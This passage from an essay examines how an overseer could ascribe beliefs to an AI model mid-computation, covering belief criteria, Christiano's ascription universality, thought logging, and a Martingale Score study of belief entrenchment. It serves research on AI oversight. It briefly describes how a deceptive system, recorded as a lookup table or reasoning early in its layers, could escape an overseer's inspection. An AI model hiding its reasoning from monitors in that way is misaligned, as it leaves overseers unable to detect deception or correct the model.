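Staffel has since expanded her account into a book, *Unfinished Business* (2025), which applies it to criminal trials, historical research and the search for mathematical proofs. In 2019 she followed Jane Friedman's view that outright belief settles a question, so that only degrees of confidence and suspended judgment could be transitional. She may have changed her mind about this, as her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a later article called "Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?"

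The third rule fits the cases in this field better than the first two, but it is the easiest to satisfy. An overseer could call the state of any running system provisional without learning anything. The label is useful only if the overseer also states which answer the system favours, how strongly, and what work remains.

### Conditions for calling a state a belief

A more cautious overseer would attribute no belief until the state passes some tests. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for calling a representation inside a language model belief-like. They were writing about models in general, and each criterion is hard to apply partway through a computation.

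| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Good reasoning may pass through a wrong answer |
| Coherence | The readings fit together, so that a claim and its negation have probabilities adding up to 1 | Full consistency may take reasoning that the model has yet to do |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works across different subjects | A probe may work on one kind of question, or at one stage, and fail at another |
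| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces its output | Later steps may not have used it yet |

It makes more sense for an overseer to demand partial coherence than full coherence. The overseer can check whether the probability of A falls when the probability of B rises, or whether rewording the question changes the reading. If the overseer demanded full coherence, Una would have no belief about the formula before her proof, because any confidence below 100% in a tautology breaks the rules of probability.

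Of the criteria, use best distinguishes the earlier cases. The probes of the Sokoban agent and GPT-OSS 20B were both accurate, but the Sokoban agent usually followed the routes that researchers wrote into its state, while GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the anachronism questions hardly changed under steering. An overseer therefore has reason to make a stronger claim about what the Sokoban agent believes than about what GPT-OSS 20B believes.

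An overseer who sets strict conditions for attributing a belief may, like the sceptical ornithologist, have nothing to report until the system has already acted. The question of whether a system holds a belief may also have no yes-or-no answer. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes Juliet, a white academic who sincerely maintains that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions and decisions suggest otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks that in such cases it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that she lacks it. If a model would answer 20 now but is on course for 19, an overseer could follow Schwitzgebel's advice by describing both dispositions without using the word "belief".

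### An overseer who knows whatever the system knows

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a standard for the overseer's knowledge that avoids having to decide which reading gives the system's true belief. Under this standard, *ascription universality* (2019), the overseer's answers about any computation should be at least as well informed as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to it. One such method might be to ask the computation questions. Another might be to assume that its moves are meant to win a game and work out what it must believe.

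To make "at least as well informed" precise, Christiano brings in a judge who compares the two. Write E for the judge's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those ascribed to the computation. The overseer *dominates* the computation if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every sufficiently simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. Suppose the judge learns that the overseer gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and that a probe of the model suggests 0.4. If the overseer dominates, the judge's own probability for A should be about 0.9. If the judge would move towards 0.4, the judge thinks the model has information that the overseer lacks.

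The Go search shows what this standard would require at a finite time. At simulation 100, the program's current choice was still move A, but anyone who read its tree could have attributed to it the knowledge that A loses. An overseer who knew only the current choice would fail the standard.

Christiano doesn't define "reasonable" formally, but the main idea is that the method of ascription must not do the difficult reasoning itself. Researchers worry about powerful probes for the same reason. This requirement probably also excludes the second rule, at least when the overseer gets the expected conclusion by running copies to the end, because the copies do the remaining reasoning.

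Whether an overseer meets the standard depends on the judge, because a judge may know a fact that the overseer doesn't. The definition also doesn't provide a way to build an overseer that meets the standard. Christiano hoped that structured debates between AI systems, or large teams of people and AI assistants, might come close.

*Nuances with ascription universality* raises a different problem. Suppose someone records everything a deceptive system would output in a lookup table. The table would do the same harm, but an overseer studying its inner workings would find no deception, because the table does no reasoning. A commenter on the piece agrees that the table is easy to dominate, but argues that the overseer should apply the standard to the process that produced it. The same problem could arise in a trained model that produces an answer in its first few layers, because if training did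 the reasoning in advance, the overseer would find no unfinished reasoning to read.

### Keeping a log of attitudes

In 2025, David Chalmers proposed *thought logging*, in which researchers would build systems to record an AI's attitudes over time. Each entry would name a proposition and the AI's attitude to it, such as a belief, a goal or a degree of confidence. Chalmers uses "attitude" broadly so that sceptics about machine belief can accept the project too.

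With a log, an overseer would not have to pick one belief for the whole run. The entry for sentence 13 could record 20 as the interrupted answer, 19 as the likely conclusion, and the conversion to decimal as the current task. But someone would still have to translate the network's numbers into propositions. Chalmers finds strengths and weaknesses in each of the current methods he considers, including probes and chains of thought, so the log would contain the errors of whichever method was used. The overseer should therefore record the method used for each entry. If a log mixed forced answers with probe readings without labeling them, a change in method could be mistaken for a change in belief.

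### Whether an opinion predicts its own change

With a log of many runs, an overseer can test whether present opinions predict the direction of later ones. Exact forecasts would not, because they have no expected change. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this test to six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned about three kinds of question: whether future events would happen, whether a conference would accept a paper, and contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView. They either wrote a chain of thought or debated a copy of themselves. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. The researchers then fitted the line

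change in probability = β₀ + β₁ × (earlier probability) + error

and called the slope β₁ the Martingale Score. For example, if opinions at 0.3 fall by 0.02 on average and opinions at 0.7 rise by 0.02, the slope is 0.04 / 0.4, or 0.1. A positive score means that opinions tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

With chains of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores.

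| Subject | Average score per step, chain of thought | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Future events | 0.037 | ±0.011 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | ±0.012 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | ±0.013 |

These effects are small at each step but can compound. At a constant slope of 0.037 per step, a gap of 0.5 between the probabilities for two questions would grow to about 0.72 in ten steps. Debate reduced the effect on questions about future events, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

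Telling a model to be critical of its first opinion hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 with an instruction to argue only for its existing view, and the margins of error overlap. All three negative scores for chains of thought came from the last instruction on the paper-acceptance questions, where it should have produced the most entrenchment.

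He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, measured by the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On future events, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With chains of thought, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one that was worse. They did not establish this link for paper acceptance, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

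The probabilities in this test come from the judge, which was told to give its own estimate as an independent observer. The test therefore measures how the text would move a reader and doesn't directly measure the reasoning model's opinions. The judges agreed fairly well with each other and with two human raters, with correlations to GPT-4o of 0.72 to 0.88, but they could still share an error. The judge received the whole chain at once and was told to score each step using only the text up to that point. If the ending influenced the early scores anyway, high early scores would tend to come before rises, and the slope would be positive even for a perfect reasoner. Random errors by the judge would lower the slope. An overseer can keep the ending from influencing earlier scores by showing the judge one more step at a time.

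A positive slope may also reflect early caution rather than entrenchment. Suppose events to which a model first gives 60% happen 80% of the time, and the model moves from 60% to 80% as it reasons. The change is predictable, but it makes the model's probabilities more accurate. Only the outcomes can distinguish this from entrenchment, so the Brier comparison is needed. The slope can also miss predictable change. If every probability rises by 0.05, the slope is zero and the drift appears only in β₀.

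The test is most useful to an overseer for checking a chosen reading. If interrupted answers drift in a predictable direction, the overseer should correct for the drift before using them as forecasts.

### What 200 past runs allow an overseer to say

An overseer can make that correction by counting. Suppose they have 200 finished runs on similar questions in which the model answered A when interrupted halfway, and they noted whether the text up to that point contained a visible revision, such as a withdrawn calculation.

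| Text up to the halfway point | Runs | Ended at A | Share | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible revision | 80 | 40 | 50% | 39–61% |
| No visible revision | 120 | 110 | 92% | 85–95% |
| All runs | 200 | 150 | 75% | 69–80% |

Suppose a new run reaches halfway with the answer A. Before reading the text, the overseer may say that it has about a 75% chance of ending at A. If they then find no revision, they should raise this to about 92%, and if they find one, they should lower it to 50%. Weighted by the shares of runs with and without a revision, these figures average to about 75% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 92%), so the first forecast had no predictable error. Reading the text also makes the forecasts more accurate. For these 200 runs, the Brier score falls from 0.19 if the overseer always says 75% to 0.15 if they use the two separate figures.

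To judge a run at its halfway point, an overseer must count only the revisions from the first half of each earlier run, because the new run's later revisions haven't happened yet. The new run must also resemble the earlier ones. As with a Go program's performance profile, harder questions, a retrained model or an adversary could make the figures wrong. An overseer who keeps dividing the earlier runs by length, subject and tone will soon have groups too small to support any conclusions.

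The 92% is a forecast of the model's conclusion, and A may still be false. If the overseer found that A was wrong in 40 of the 110 runs that ended at A without a visible revision, the forecast for a new run would still be 92%. To estimate the chance that A is correct, the overseer would need a separate count against an answer key.

The figures also don't show that the model already believes A. Suppose the overseer has another 100 runs in which the halfway answer was B, and 75 of those also ended at A. Then runs on these questions end at A 75% of the time whichever answer the model gives halfway, so that rate is not evidence of what the model believes at that point. Even when the halfway answer does help predict the final one, it may be a guess that the remaining work happens to confirm. In the version where nobody interrupts Una, she finishes the proof and becomes virtually certain that the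 formula is a tautology. Someone who knew her habits could have predicted that certainty while she was still only 80% confident.
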